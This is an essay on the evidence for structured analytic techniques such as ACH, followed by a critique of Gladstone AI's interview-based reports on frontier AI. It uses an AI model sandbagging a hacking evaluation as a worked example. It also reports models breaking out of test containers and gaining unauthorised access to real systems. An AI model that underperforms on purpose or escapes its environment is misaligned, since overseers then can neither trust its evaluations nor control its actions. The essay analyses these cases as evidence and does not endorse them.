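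Heuer and Pherson wrote less about proof that the techniques work. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a pilot review for RAND by Artner, Girven and Bruce, quotes their argument that a technique has "face validity" if it targets a proven weakness in human thinking and appears to succeed. But analysts who have just filled in a careful table may feel that it helped even if it didn't. Heuer and Pherson's manual also outlines procedures for evaluating the techniques, according to the extracts in *Notes on Structured Analytic Techniques for Intelligence Analysis* (2021). In a 2010 online discussion, Heuer wrote that he would be inclined to ignore any test of ACH that didn't replicate exactly how the agencies used it, and to rely on common sense.

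### How three of the techniques work

In a key assumptions check, analysts write down what has to be true for their conclusion to hold, then question each item. Artner and colleagues describe a CIA paper that uses this technique. The paper identifies four assumptions behind a widely shared judgement. For each one, it covers the evidence for and against, the gaps in information, what would follow if the assumption was wrong, and whether it had once been correct but no longer was. In a study of AI-assisted hacking, one such assumption might be that only a few companies can build the most capable models.

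In devil's advocacy, someone makes the strongest case they can against the prevailing view, whether or not they believe that case, to test how well the view holds up.

ACH is more elaborate. It has eight steps:

1. List all the plausible hypotheses.
2. List the significant evidence.
3. Draw a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence, and rate how consistent each piece is with each hypothesis, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent).
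4. Remove evidence that doesn't help to tell the hypotheses apart.
5. Add up the negative ratings for each hypothesis, ignoring the positive ones, and tentatively favour the hypothesis with the least evidence against it.
6. Check whether the conclusion would change if a few critical pieces of evidence were wrong or meant something else.
7. Report the conclusions.
8. Name future events that would support or undermine them.

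The fifth step is the most disputed. It rests on the idea that evidence consistent with a favoured hypothesis often fits the others equally well, so analysts learn more from evidence that contradicts it. Karl Popper made a related argument about science, that no number of white swans proves that all swans are white but a single black one disproves it. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, object that Popper's argument applies to universal claims. Intelligence questions usually concern particular cases, such as whether a certain country is building a nuclear weapon, and a single piece of evidence rarely rules out either answer.

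### A table that gives the wrong answer

Suppose an AI company's new model scores lower than the previous one on a test of hacking skill. The test software may have a fault, or the model may have deliberately underperformed ("sandbagging"). The table gives invented probabilities of five pieces of evidence under each hypothesis, with ratings an analyst might reasonably choose.

| Evidence | Chance if there is a fault | Rating | Chance if the model is sandbagging | Rating |
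|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many runs ended in time-outs | 90% | +2 | 50% | 0 |
| Engineers had changed the software that week | 90% | +2 | 50% | 0 |
| Scores also fell on unrelated tests | 90% | +2 | 50% | 0 |
| Scores rose when engineers restored the old software | 90% | +2 | 50% | 0 |
| The model still solved the hardest task | 10% | −2 | 30% | −1 |
| **Total of negative ratings** | | **−2** | | **−1** |

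The last piece of evidence fits neither hypothesis well. A fault that cuts runs short should affect the hardest task most, and a model trying to look weak would probably fail that task. ACH favours sandbagging because it counts only this row.

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities, uses all five rows. Each of the first four is 1.8 times as likely if there is a fault (0.9 / 0.5), and the last is a third as likely (0.1 / 0.3). If the two hypotheses start out equally likely and the pieces of evidence are independent, the odds in favour of a fault are:

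1.8⁴ × 1/3 ≈ 3.5 to 1

That makes a fault 78 per cent likely. If faults also cause such drops four times as often as sandbagging does, the odds of a fault rise to 14 to 1, or 93 per cent. ACH has no step for including base rates, meaning how common each explanation is before anyone looks at the evidence.

The fourth step of ACH, which removes evidence that doesn't help tell the hypotheses apart, wouldn't correct the mistake, since every row does help. The sixth step, which checks whether the conclusion depends on a few items, might correct it. Both totals are zero without the last row, so a careful analyst would notice that the ranking depended on that one item.

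The ratings are another source of error. Mandel and colleagues imagine three analysts who agree that five pieces of evidence count weakly against one hypothesis and three count more strongly against another. All three give the first hypothesis a total of −5. But they differ over how strong evidence must be to be rated −2, so their totals for the second are −6, −5 and −3. Under the rule, one analyst favours the first hypothesis, another scores the two equally and the last favours the second, although they agree about the evidence.

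ACH doesn't include guidance on how to treat overlapping evidence either. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) describes an earlier experiment in which people using ACH tended to rate two perfectly correlated clues as if they were independent. Making the overlap more obvious strengthened this tendency. In an interview study, an analyst could easily give two people who repeat the same colleague's story separate rows in the ACH matrix.

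### Fifty analysts and four tribes

Mandel and colleagues ran one of the few experiments on the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) that measured the accuracy of working analysts. They recruited 50 people on a training course at a British intelligence organisation, with an average of 14 months' experience, and randomly assigned half to an ACH group and half to a control group. The ACH group took the course's half-day ACH training before the experiment and used the technique on the task. The control group could work in any way they liked and took the training afterwards.

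The task was to judge which of four tribes a captured man belonged to. The analysts knew each tribe's share of the region's population: Acanda 5 per cent, Bango 20, Conda 30 and Dengo 45. They also had 12 clues, such as being under 40 or speaking a certain language. They knew how common each clue was in every tribe and whether it applied to the man. In the scenario he had taken a truth serum, so the analysts could assume he wasn't lying. If the clues are independent, Bayes' theorem gives probabilities of 8 per cent for Acanda, 15 for Bango, 46 for Conda and 31 for Dengo.

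An analyst who combined all 12 clues perfectly but ignored the base rates would rank Acanda first, at about 36 per cent, and Conda second, at 33 per cent, even though Acanda is the least likely answer.

*The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) later studied the written work of the same 50 people. The table combines results from both papers.

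| | ACH group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Average error per tribe | 26 points | 21 points |
| Sum of the probabilities for the four tribes | 177% | 154% |
| Sum of the probabilities for "friendly" and "hostile" | 95% | 98% |
| Correlation between ratings of the clues and their real usefulness | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| Picked the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Considered all 12 clues | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
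| Used the base rates | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Tested whether the conclusion was sensitive to assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |

The ACH group's errors were larger, but the difference was not statistically significant. If ACH had no effect, a gap at least this big would appear about one time in seven. The groups were also about equally bad at ranking the tribes. So the experiment gives no reason to think ACH helped, and only weak evidence that it made the probability estimates less accurate.

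Analysts who used ACH were much better at recognising which clues were useful, presumably because they had to compare each clue with every tribe. But this didn't make them more accurate. In the control group, people who judged the clues well also tended to give better probabilities, but in the ACH group the two skills were almost unrelated. Mandel and colleagues suggest that the rule for adding up the ratings may be the cause, though they hadn't predicted this result and want others to try to reproduce it.

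### The whole and its parts

The probabilities for the four tribes should have added up to 100 per cent, because the man had to belong to exactly one. The totals of 154 and 177 per cent are examples of the unpacking effect, in which the probabilities people give to the parts of something add up to more than the probability they give to the whole. Two of the tribes were friendly and two hostile, and when the analysts judged only which kind the man belonged to, their answers added up to nearly 100 per cent. Judging the four tribes separately raised the total by 56 percentage points in the control group and 82 in the ACH group. That difference between the groups was again suggestive but not conclusive.

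The effect also appears outside puzzles about tribes. In earlier experiments, Mandel asked students to forecast terrorism, either as a whole or split into attacks by Al Qaeda and attacks by others. On average, the split forecasts added up to 2.4 times the single forecast. An interviewer who asks separately about AI disasters caused by terrorists, by accidents and by systems outside human control should expect something similar. The answers could add up to a much higher probability than the same experts would give for AI disaster as a whole.

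### Correcting and averaging the answers

Mandel and colleagues then tested whether arithmetic adjustments could improve the analysts' finished probabilities. The first method, coherence correction, replaces an analyst's probabilities with the nearest set that obeys the rules of probability. If an analyst gives the four tribes 20, 30, 40 and 30 per cent, the total is 120, so the correction subtracts five points from each, giving 15, 25, 35 and 25.

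This correction reduced the average error from 23 points to 15. It helped the ACH group more, because their totals had been further above 100, and afterwards the groups were practically the same. An even simpler correction, dividing each probability by the analyst's total, reduced the error to 13 points. Averaging the corrected answers of all 50 analysts reduced it to 9, 61 per cent below the original. Most of the gain from averaging came with the first three analysts.

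These gains are less impressive given that someone who knew nothing and gave each tribe 25 per cent would have had an average error of 13.5 points. The typical analyst did worse than this before correction and at best about equally well afterwards. Averaging also reduced the error of randomly generated answers by a similar amount, because extreme answers cancel out. But averaging steadily improved the ranking of the tribes only in the real analysts' answers, so the analysts evidently had some knowledge that was hard to see in any one person's numbers.

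The experiment used only one problem with one set of correct probabilities, so the exact size of the gains means little. More fundamentally, interview studies can use the correction only if they collect probabilities for a complete set of possibilities. Averaging requires only that several people answer the same question, and formal procedures such as the IDEA protocol already include it.

### Whether the test was fair to ACH

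Dhami and colleagues' study of the written work found that few analysts followed ACH closely, which gives the technique's defenders their best reply. Only 5 of the 25 based their choice solely on evidence against each tribe, while 19 counted evidence both for and against. Only one applied the rating scale consistently to all the clues. The experiment therefore tested how ACH performs after half a day's training, not how it would perform if people followed every step.

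For a team choosing a technique, it is probably more useful to know how analysts perform after half a day's training. The analysts were sensible to disobey the instruction to ignore supporting evidence, because following it discards information.

Defenders can also object that real problems don't come with exact percentages and a truth serum. Both papers argue that if ACH doesn't help on a tidy problem, there is no reason to expect it to help on a messy one. That is persuasive for weighing evidence but not for thinking of hypotheses, which is where the analysts in the Iraq case most needed help. The researchers supplied all four tribes as hypotheses, so the task couldn't show whether ACH leads analysts to consider an explanation they would otherwise have missed.

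Karvetski and Mandel used messier evidence when they asked 227 Canadian graduates, who were not intelligence analysts, to judge whether the suspect in each of six graffiti cases was a gang member or a street artist. A background check might report that the suspect was "likely" to be one or the other, and two informants had Admiralty grades for reliability and credibility. Participants first said what probability each phrase or grade conveyed to them, so the researchers could work out what each participant's own numbers implied.

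ACH showed no advantage on any consistency test. The six cases formed three pairs, identical except for swapped labels, so a consistent person would have given matching answers to both cases in a pair. The answers differed by an average of 22 points with ACH and 18 without it, a difference of borderline statistical significance. People using ACH also tended to treat nearly worthless evidence as if it favoured the hypothesis it mentioned. The cases had no correct answers, so the study tested consistency and not accuracy.

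### Experiments on confirmation bias

Heuer designed ACH mainly to reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to give more weight to evidence that fits what one already believes. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) tested whether it does so in an experiment with 24 employees of a research company, half of whom had worked in intelligence. The participants read 60 pieces of evidence about an explosion on the battleship USS Iowa in 1989. The possible causes were a loading error, a spark from static electricity and sabotage by a crew member. The researchers arranged the evidence so that the first half favoured the loading error and sabotage, while the full set favoured static electricity.

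Participants could usually tell whether evidence supported or contradicted their current belief, but they gave more weight to supporting evidence. ACH reduced this bias only among people with no experience of intelligence work. Dhami and colleagues point out that the experienced participants were less biased to begin with, so there was less for ACH to correct. The study divided 24 people by both technique and experience, so each group was tiny, and neither the benefit for inexperienced participants nor the lack of one for experienced participants is well established.

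Whitesmith also tested ACH on an intelligence scenario, in an experiment published in 2019. ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the influence of the order in which people received the evidence.

*The CACHE study* (Convertino, Billman and colleagues, 2008) examined nine teams of three students. All the teams used a shared version of ACH, so the study can't show whether the technique helped. But teams whose members began with different views were less biased than like-minded teams, and so were people working alone. If this holds more widely, a research team whose members already agree won't overcome its bias by filling in an ACH table together.

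The strongest result in ACH's favour comes from a study published by an American military intelligence college in 2000. Structured hypothesis testing markedly improved analysts' accuracy on one problem but had little effect on another.

### Coulthart's favourable review

Stephen Coulthart reached a much more positive conclusion in the dissertation *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, which evaluated 12 techniques using a sample from a large body of research and found moderate to strong evidence for ACH, brainstorming and devil's advocacy. In a 2017 article, Coulthart called the evidence for ACH "highly credible".

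Mandel and colleagues consider this unwarranted. Many of the studies were very small, some had no proper control group, and almost none measured accuracy. They also think ACH failed where it mattered in the Iowa experiment, since it had no effect on the people with intelligence experience.

Coulthart's more detailed findings fit the critics' case better than the overall verdict does. They suggest that weighing evidence matters more than looking for evidence against a hypothesis, and an experiment with 21 graduate students suggested the same. This is close to the critics' complaint about how ACH adds up its ratings.

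A later critical review found only seven articles, describing six experiments, that tested ACH. It concluded that the technique as a whole had little or no benefit and might do harm, although parts of it could be useful. The critics' evidence is less independent than the number of papers suggests, because Mandel took part in much of the research and the two papers on the tribes describe the same 50 people. But Whitesmith worked separately, as did Cheikes and colleagues, and neither study found that ACH reliably reduces bias. Coulthart's broader verdict on ACH therefore looks too generous.

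### Brainstorming and devil's advocacy

A 2023 review of three techniques found support for brainstorming and devil's advocacy but not for analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). However, researchers have found that five people brainstorming alone produce more distinct ideas than five people in a room together. Coulthart likewise found that meeting face to face reduces creativity. Groups produce fewer ideas partly because people have to wait their turn and some hold back ideas that might sound foolish. Someone drawing up a list of AI risks should therefore ask each expert to write down ideas before the group meets.

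The evidence for devil's advocacy is less consistent. Some experiments have found that it improves predictions or group decisions, and Coulthart concluded that conflict tends to improve analysis. But Artner and colleagues cite studies in which devil's advocacy did not necessarily lead people to re-examine their assumptions, and sometimes made them more confident in the view being challenged.

Both results are plausible. An appointed critic can raise arguments and facts that the group has overlooked. But the group's members know the critic is playing a part, so they can dismiss the arguments and feel that their view has passed a test. A well-informed expert who really disagrees is likely to be more useful than a colleague assigned to pretend, if the research team can find one.

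### Curing one bias by feeding its opposite

Welton Chang and colleagues (2018), in *Restructuring Structured Analytic Techniques in Intelligence*, make two criticisms that apply well beyond ACH. The first is that many biases have an opposite: people can be overconfident or underconfident, and they can cling to a belief or abandon it too easily. A technique meant to correct one error may cause the other, and intelligence agencies don't measure which error their analysts tend to make before they use it.

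A training course that made everyone's forecasts 15 percentage points less extreme could help overconfident forecasters but hurt underconfident ones. The officials in Friedman's surveys gave 90 per cent to statements that were true 57 per cent of the time. Moving to 75 per cent would improve their Brier score on those statements from 0.354 to 0.278. If an underconfident analyst's 75 per cent forecasts came true 90 per cent of the time, moving them to 60 per cent would worsen the score from 0.113 to 0.180. The Canadian analysts were already underconfident, so a course on the dangers of overconfidence could have made their forecasts less useful.

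The second criticism concerns noise, the random variation between judgements that ought to be the same. The techniques break a problem into small steps, which is assumed to make reasoning more reliable, but every step requires another judgement. A full ACH table for the four tribes has 48 ratings, and analysts have to decide for themselves what "inconsistent" means in each. Chang and colleagues would predict both the erratic ratings that Dhami and colleagues found and the slightly lower consistency of ACH users in the graffiti cases, though the lower consistency could be due to chance.

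These criticisms show that a technique needs testing on the people who will use it and that the test should look for errors in both directions, but not that structure always does harm.

### When accuracy is not the aim

A scoping study has to avoid missing important risks and let readers see how the researchers reached their conclusions, but it doesn't have to estimate probabilities. The techniques may be more useful for those two purposes than for estimation, although the evidence is mostly indirect.

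Artner and colleagues examined 63 American intelligence products from 2013 and 2014 and found signs of structured techniques in 18. Those 18 generally considered a wider range of outcomes, while the others tended to assume that current trends would continue. Products with an explicit assumptions check were especially clear about which statements were assumptions and which were judgements. But products with and without structured techniques seldom described the reliability of their sources, and many that offered alternative scenarios didn't explain where the scenarios came from.

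This was a pilot study, and Artner and colleagues say the sample can't support general conclusions. They judged quality themselves and did not check whether the papers' forecasts came true. Analysts may also have chosen the techniques for subjects that already had several possible outcomes, and those papers would have covered a wider range anyway.

A wider range isn't always an improvement, either. Philip Tetlock found in two experiments that developing scenarios made predictions less accurate, perhaps because a vivid story makes an outcome seem more likely, as the unpacking effect would suggest. Heuer and Pherson reply that agencies use scenarios to prepare policymakers for several futures, not to predict which will happen. That defence is fair as long as nobody later assigns probabilities to the scenarios one at a time.

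The evidence against the claim that structure makes reasoning transparent is more direct. Nine of the 25 analysts who used ACH reached a conclusion that didn't match their own final table, so a reader who relied on those tables to see how the analysts had decided would have been misled. However, the ACH group was more likely to consider every clue and far more likely to check whether the conclusion depended on a doubtful assumption. Neither advantage depends on adding up the negative ratings.

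One experiment recruited American graduates online and compared unaided reasoning, a conventional technique with steps in a fixed order, and a flexible technique that let people move between tasks as they wished. The flexible technique produced the best reasoning. The researchers scored the quality of the written arguments, not whether the answers were right, so the result supports using the flexible technique to explain a judgement more than to reach one.

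Analysts often object that structured techniques take too long, and Artner and colleagues heard this in nearly all their interviews. Yet in Coulthart's survey of 80 analysts at one American agency, those under more time pressure were not significantly less likely to use the techniques. Training and a belief in the techniques' value made more difference. A team with a few weeks can reasonably list rival explanations and check its main assumptions, since both take little time and leave a record that readers can inspect. It has much less reason to complete an ACH table, and should not choose which explanation to believe by the table's totals.

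## Gladstone AI's two interview-based reports on frontier AI

Gladstone AI, a small company that briefs US officials on artificial intelligence, based two widely reported studies on interviews. It interviewed more than 200 people for the first, published in 2024, and more than 100 for the second, published in 2025. Each study took about a year, so they are better evidence about the interview method than about the effect of a short deadline. Gladstone stated its most prominent claim about Chinese spying far more firmly than its published evidence supports. But the insiders it interviewed seem to have been well informed about how fast AI would take over programming.

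### Two year-long investigations

The first report grew out of Gladstone's own briefings. The brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who run the company, had been warning officials about AI since 2021, according to TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*. After Jeremie Harris and Mark Beall, then Gladstone's chief executive, briefed the State Department bureau that deals with weapons proliferation, the bureau invited bids for a report on AI risk, and Gladstone won the $250,000 contract. Such work often begins this way, but it means the company had told officials the danger was serious before they paid it to assess that danger.

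Harris, Harris and Beall (2024), in *Defense in Depth*, describe thirteen months of work and conversations with people in the American, British and Canadian governments, cloud computing companies, AI safety organisations and frontier AI companies. They warn that people could use advanced AI as a weapon and that its developers could lose control of it. Their plan starts with temporary safeguards and export controls, and ends with an international agency and a regulator that licenses AI development. They concede that some of their recommendations "may be flawed" and that specialists should vet them. The State Department stressed that the report did not represent the government's views.

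On the day the report became public, Beall launched a super PAC (a group that can raise unlimited money to influence elections) to campaign for AI safety laws. He had left Gladstone by then. The launch may be a sign of sincerity, but it may also mean he had a stake in how alarming the findings were.

In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) asked how the US government could secure and control a project to build superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at every task. Over twelve months, they interviewed former special forces operators, intelligence professionals, AI researchers, constitutional lawyers and data centre executives, among others. The public version has 62 pages and many redactions.

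### A forecast from a handful of people

For the 2024 report, Gladstone asked experts at frontier labs how likely AI was to cause "global and irreversible effects" that year. Egan, in *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene*, reports that the answers ranged from 4 to 20 per cent and that Gladstone called them informal and probably biased. Krietzberg (2024), in *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report*, adds that Gladstone had asked only "5-10" people, not 200, as one of the Harris brothers later wrote online. The people working on the most advanced systems gave the higher numbers.

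No such catastrophe occurred in 2024, so the lowest estimate (4 per cent) has a Brier score of 0.0016 and the highest (20 per cent) has a score of 0.04. Both scores look excellent, but any low forecast scores well when a rare event does not happen. The outcome is little evidence of which estimate was more accurate, because a year without a catastrophe was only 1.2 times as likely if the true chance was 4 per cent as if it was 20 per cent (0.96 / 0.80).

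The question was also too loose to score strictly. In a summary on Twitter, Gladstone described it as the chance of ending up "on a path to" a catastrophe during 2024. Someone who answered 20 per cent could still maintain that the world was on such a path, even without a catastrophe. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2024), in *On the Gladstone Report*, instead took a catastrophe to mean something like 1,000 deaths or $200 billion of damage. He would have answered near the low end on that definition, but would have thought the same numbers "crazy high" for human extinction.

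### How Gladstone found its interviewees

GZERO asked in *Avoiding extinction* how Gladstone had chosen its 200 interviewees. Jeremie Harris replied that the company already knew the field's main contributors, had spoken to many of them personally, and had sought out all the important groups with informed opinions, including people sceptical of AI risk. Gladstone also held workshops in which officials and weapons experts tried to find faults in its analysis. This is more scrutiny than most interview studies get, though the officials could criticise only what Gladstone chose to show them.

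For the 2025 report, Harris and Harris again relied on personal contacts. They had spent four years working with "a network of insiders" at AI labs and national security agencies. They trace their interest in the subject to 2020 conversations with "the right friends at OpenAI", and they say Silicon Valley gossip is surprisingly reliable if you know the right people.

These contacts gave them access that a stranger would not have had. Some lab employees told them that their employers tried to stop researchers from talking to the government. But the same contacts probably skewed the sample, because anxious employees had a reason to seek Gladstone out that contented ones lacked. In TIME's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says*, Jeremie Harris described the first project as "a de-facto clearing house" for researchers who doubted that their employers would avoid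 catastrophe.

The reports therefore show that some people inside the labs were seriously worried, but not how common this worry was. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* draws on a broader survey, analysing 3,718 responses from AI researchers to an open question about what worried them most. Nearly a quarter mentioned some form of misuse, overuse or uncritical use, while existential threats made up only a small fraction of the worries. The contrast shows how much the answer depends on who is asked, but it doesn't refute Gladstone, because most AI researchers don't work at frontier labs and people who name misuse first may also fear extinction.

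Harris and Harris give no breakdown of their 100 interviewees by employer or occupation, no interview guide and no count of refusals. They do report that twelve current or former lab researchers discussed the chance that people would lose control of a superintelligent AI once somebody built it, with typical estimates from 10 to 80 per cent. They saw no noticeable difference between researchers with and without a financial interest in the labs, and took this as evidence against the theory that companies exaggerate the danger to obtain regulations that favour them.

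Checking whether a financial interest affected the answers was a good idea, but twelve people are too few to tell. Suppose six had a financial interest and six did not, and the answers within each group had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. A 95 per cent interval for the difference between the two averages would then extend about 32 points in each direction, so a gap of 20 points would be easy to miss. The researchers without a financial interest were also recruited through the same network as the others.

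Harris and Harris probably reported their contacts' beliefs accurately. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that by September 2026 leading researchers were openly putting the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10 or 20 per cent, and sometimes much higher. These estimates confirm what insiders thought, but they don't show that the insiders were right.

### What supports "almost certainly"

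In the executive summary of the 2025 report, Harris and Harris write, without giving a source, that "All of our frontier labs are almost certainly CCP-penetrated" (CCP stands for Chinese Communist Party). They repeat the claim in their introduction as a reason why the country can't leave such important technology to the labs. The only direct support for "almost certainly" comes about thirty pages later, where they attribute the assessment to one former defence official with long experience of counterintelligence. They don't explain whether he had seen evidence from each lab or was reasoning from how Chinese intelligence usually works.

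Other interviewees were less definite. A former OpenAI researcher said the company's leaders knew that China had "probably penetrated them", but added that he had no direct knowledge of what they were thinking. A former executive of the Defense Innovation Unit, part of the Defense Department, spoke of how compromised one lab "might be" and thought legislators who knew this would want to shut everything down. The former defence official also told Harris and Harris how legislators would react if they understood the problem. The two remarks are similar enough that they may come from the same man. A reader who counts them as two sources could be repeating the mistake intelligence agencies made with Curveball's reports.

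"Almost certain" means 95 to 99 per cent on the American probability yardstick. The claim is especially demanding because it covers every lab at once. If there were five labs and China's success at each was independent, the chance for each would have to be 99 per cent for the chance of all five to reach 95 per cent (0.99⁵ ≈ 0.95). A country that can get into one lab can probably get into others, so the requirement is somewhat lower. But Harris and Harris use "almost certainly" at least nine times without defining it, and they don't define "penetrated" either. It could mean that one employee passes on office gossip, or that spies can copy a model whenever they like.

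They do cite public evidence of Chinese spying. Hackers had sent deceptive emails to OpenAI employees, a former Google engineer had passed AI trade secrets to Chinese firms, and Chinese state-backed hackers had obtained a Microsoft key that gave them access to sensitive customer data. These cases don't depend on Gladstone's contacts, and together they make it very likely that China has stolen something from at least one important American AI company. They are much weaker evidence that China has penetrated all of them.

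In Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, gives a further reason to take the claim seriously. He points out that criminal gangs had stolen from the chip company Nvidia, and that China's intelligence services are far more capable than those gangs. This is a strong argument that China could break into the labs, but it doesn't establish whether China has done so at each one.

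Harris and Harris go further and recommend assuming that the Chinese government knows all the labs' algorithmic secrets and has passed them to Chinese companies. They acknowledge having no specific information about which companies received them. The assumption is sensible for security planning, since a lab that wrongly assumes a theft loses less than one that wrongly assumes it is safe, but a reader could easily mistake it for a finding.

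An anecdote the brothers told The Washington Times (2024) shows how hard the claim would be to disprove. A security official at one lab had reportedly argued that China can't have stolen the lab's work, because no Chinese model had matched it. The Harrises found this naive, since thieves don't usually reveal what they have stolen. They were right that the lack of a matching model was poor evidence of safety, but anyone who treats a matching Chinese model as a sign of theft has to treat its absence as at least weak evidence against theft. American analysts made a similar error before the Iraq war when they explained failed searches for weapons as Iraqi deception. Edouard Harris had also heard the anecdote indirectly, from an insider who told him about a colleague's conversation with the official.

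The evidence Gladstone published would justify calling it "likely" that Chinese spies have had some success at several frontier labs. To believe with at least 95 per cent confidence that they have had some success at every frontier lab, readers have to trust the judgement of one unnamed man, who may have had excellent classified evidence.

### Anonymous accounts of different quality

Interviewees had good reasons to stay anonymous. Jeremie Harris told TIME that many lab employees believed they would lose influence over later decisions if they spoke publicly. Gladstone also declined to say which labs had which security problems, to protect its sources, who would otherwise have told it little. But how convincing an anonymous account is still depends on what the person could see and what other evidence supports it.

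| Claim in the 2025 report | Who made it | Other support |
|---|---|---|
| China has almost certainly penetrated all frontier labs | One former defence official | Public cases of spying on some companies |
| An attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 could disable a $2 billion data centre for six months or more | A former special forces operator | The centre's security lead estimated the repair time |
| Two flaws together let people reach and copy valuable OpenAI models | One former OpenAI researcher | None in public |
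| AI wrote as much as half of a lab's code by February 2025 | An unstated number of lab insiders | Some later public statements by executives |

The data centre claim is the best supported of the interview-based claims. In November 2024, Harris and Harris visited a working centre with former special forces operators to look for ways to attack it. One operator estimated that he could destroy a key component for under $20,000 if he had the necessary parts. When asked how long repairs would take, the centre's own security lead answered, "A year? Six months at least." Each man was speaking about what he knew best, and the security lead had no obvious reason to exaggerate his site's weakness. However, nobody carried out the attack, and the visit covered only one building. Harris and Harris left out the method because publishing it would help attackers.

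They also watched a demonstration in which hackers worked out the structure of a small AI model from the power its hardware consumed. They then judged it "plausible" that some governments could use similar leaks to steal a large model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. The demonstration supports the general idea that power use can reveal information about a model, but it is far from showing that a large model's weights could be stolen this way. The passage that might connect the two is redacted.

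The account of the two OpenAI flaws comes from one former employee. He said he had known of the first and later learned of the second, which other staff had already recorded in the company's internal messages. By his account, management left both unaddressed for months, and he didn't know whether anyone had since fixed them. An OpenAI spokesperson told Perrigo that it was "not entirely clear what these claims refer to" but that they appeared outdated. The spokesperson neither confirmed nor denied that the flaws had existed, though the redactions would have made a specific answer difficult. An independent reviewer with access to the internal messages could have settled the matter without identifying the former employee.

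Google DeepMind gave a similarly general reply to Gladstone's earlier security claims, telling The Washington Times that it took security seriously. Statements like these add almost nothing to what readers know, since careful and careless companies would probably both refuse to discuss security flaws in public.

### Disagreement in the footnotes

To their credit, Harris and Harris include some disagreement, in three footnotes. In the first, they quote the former OpenAI researcher's view that labs understand the threat from foreign spies but don't care. In another, they report that some current OpenAI employees did not share a former colleague's contempt for the company's board. In the third, they admit that not everyone thinks more capable models are becoming harder to control, though they say that specialists who have worked on the problem "almost universally" see a significant chance of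 losing control.

None of these people disputes the main security claim. The first dissenter disagrees only about the labs' motives and accepts that China has probably penetrated the labs. The report would have been more persuasive if Gladstone had been able to find a lab security chief or counterintelligence officer who argued that penetration was less than certain.

In another footnote, Harris and Harris overrule an expert source. The Department of Energy told them in December 2024 that nobody could assemble more than one gigawatt of power at a single site within the next couple of years. They thought three to five gigawatts possible with large gas turbines. They cited how quickly Elon Musk's xAI had built its Memphis data centre, and said that a couple of people working on such turbines had confirmed their figure. They guessed that the department had considered only low-carbon sources.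 Readers can at least see the dispute and judge it. The footnote links to an article about approval for 150 megawatts in Memphis, which shows that xAI built quickly but not that anyone could build twenty times as much.

Mowshowitz's response to the 2024 report suggests that such evidence does little to persuade doubters. He already agreed with most of Gladstone's picture before reading the report, but he thought it failed to convince an informed sceptic. David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, told Krietzberg that there was "a lot of hype" in it but also real threats, and he liked several of its recommendations.

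### The insiders' forecasts about code

A few of the insiders' statements were about events outsiders could later observe. In February 2025, people at frontier labs told Harris and Harris that AI had written as much as 50 per cent of their lab's codebase, and that they expected 75 per cent by the end of the year. The report does not name the labs or explain how the share was measured, so nobody can properly score this forecast.

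The definition makes a great difference. A codebase is all the code a company has. If AI had written half of it in February, and then wrote every new line for the rest of the year, the codebase would have had to double in size for the AI share to reach 75 per cent:

(0.5 + 1) / (1 + 1) = 0.75

The company could also reach that point by having AI rewrite half of the code people had written. Either would be extraordinary in ten months. If the insiders meant the share of new code, the forecast was much less bold.

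Public statements fit the second reading better. Google's chief executive said in April 2025 that well over 30 per cent of the company's new code involved AI suggestions that engineers had accepted. In October 2025, Anthropic's chief executive said that AI was writing about 90 per cent of the code there. The two companies may have measured different things, and both benefit from high numbers because they sell AI programming tools. Still, by late 2026 AI was writing most of the leading labs' code. The insiders were right about the direction and probably close on the timing for at least one lab.

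Their other forecast was that AI would be able to automate most software engineering work in less than a year, by about April 2026. Harris and Harris write that their interviews "strongly suggest that belief is well-founded and genuine". Interviews are good evidence that a belief is genuine, but to show that it was well founded, they would have needed test results or measurements of how much work AI was already doing.

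By December 2026 the best models often completed software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The forecast arguably came true, perhaps a little late, if it is judged by hours spent writing and fixing code. It arguably hasn't yet if the work also includes deciding what to build and taking responsibility for the result. We can't choose between these readings without an agreed measure, but the insiders were closer to the truth than anyone who dismissed the forecast in 2025 as sales talk.

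The report's warnings about containment have also held up. Harris and Harris described how an OpenAI model had broken out of its software container during a hacking test to finish its task, and they expected such behaviour to get worse. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their models had left test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems (Fortune, 2026). However, OpenAI had itself published the container incident, so a careful reader of public documents could have made the same forecast in 2025 without secret interviews.

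### Whether partial insiders knew more than neutral outsiders

Current and former lab employees are biased sources, since they may own shares in the company, believe strongly in its mission, or have left on bad terms. Harris and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that AI companies may have incentives to exaggerate what their systems will soon do. A cautious sponsor might therefore prefer to interview professors with no stake in the outcome.

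That would have been a mistake about programming. The insiders used unreleased models every day and could see how much of their own work the models were doing. In March 2024, Bader stressed how often AI systems invented facts, and thought artificial general intelligence was still a long way off. His caution was reasonable given the public evidence, but progress since then has looked more like what the insiders expected. The comparison is unfair, because he and the insiders answered different questions a year apart. Outside experts' forecasts in public surveys are easier to score.

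One successful forecast also can't show that the insiders had good judgement, because people who always predict rapid progress will be right whenever progress is rapid. A better test would include cases where lab employees expected a breakthrough that never came, but the Gladstone reports don't record enough dated forecasts for anyone to look for such cases.

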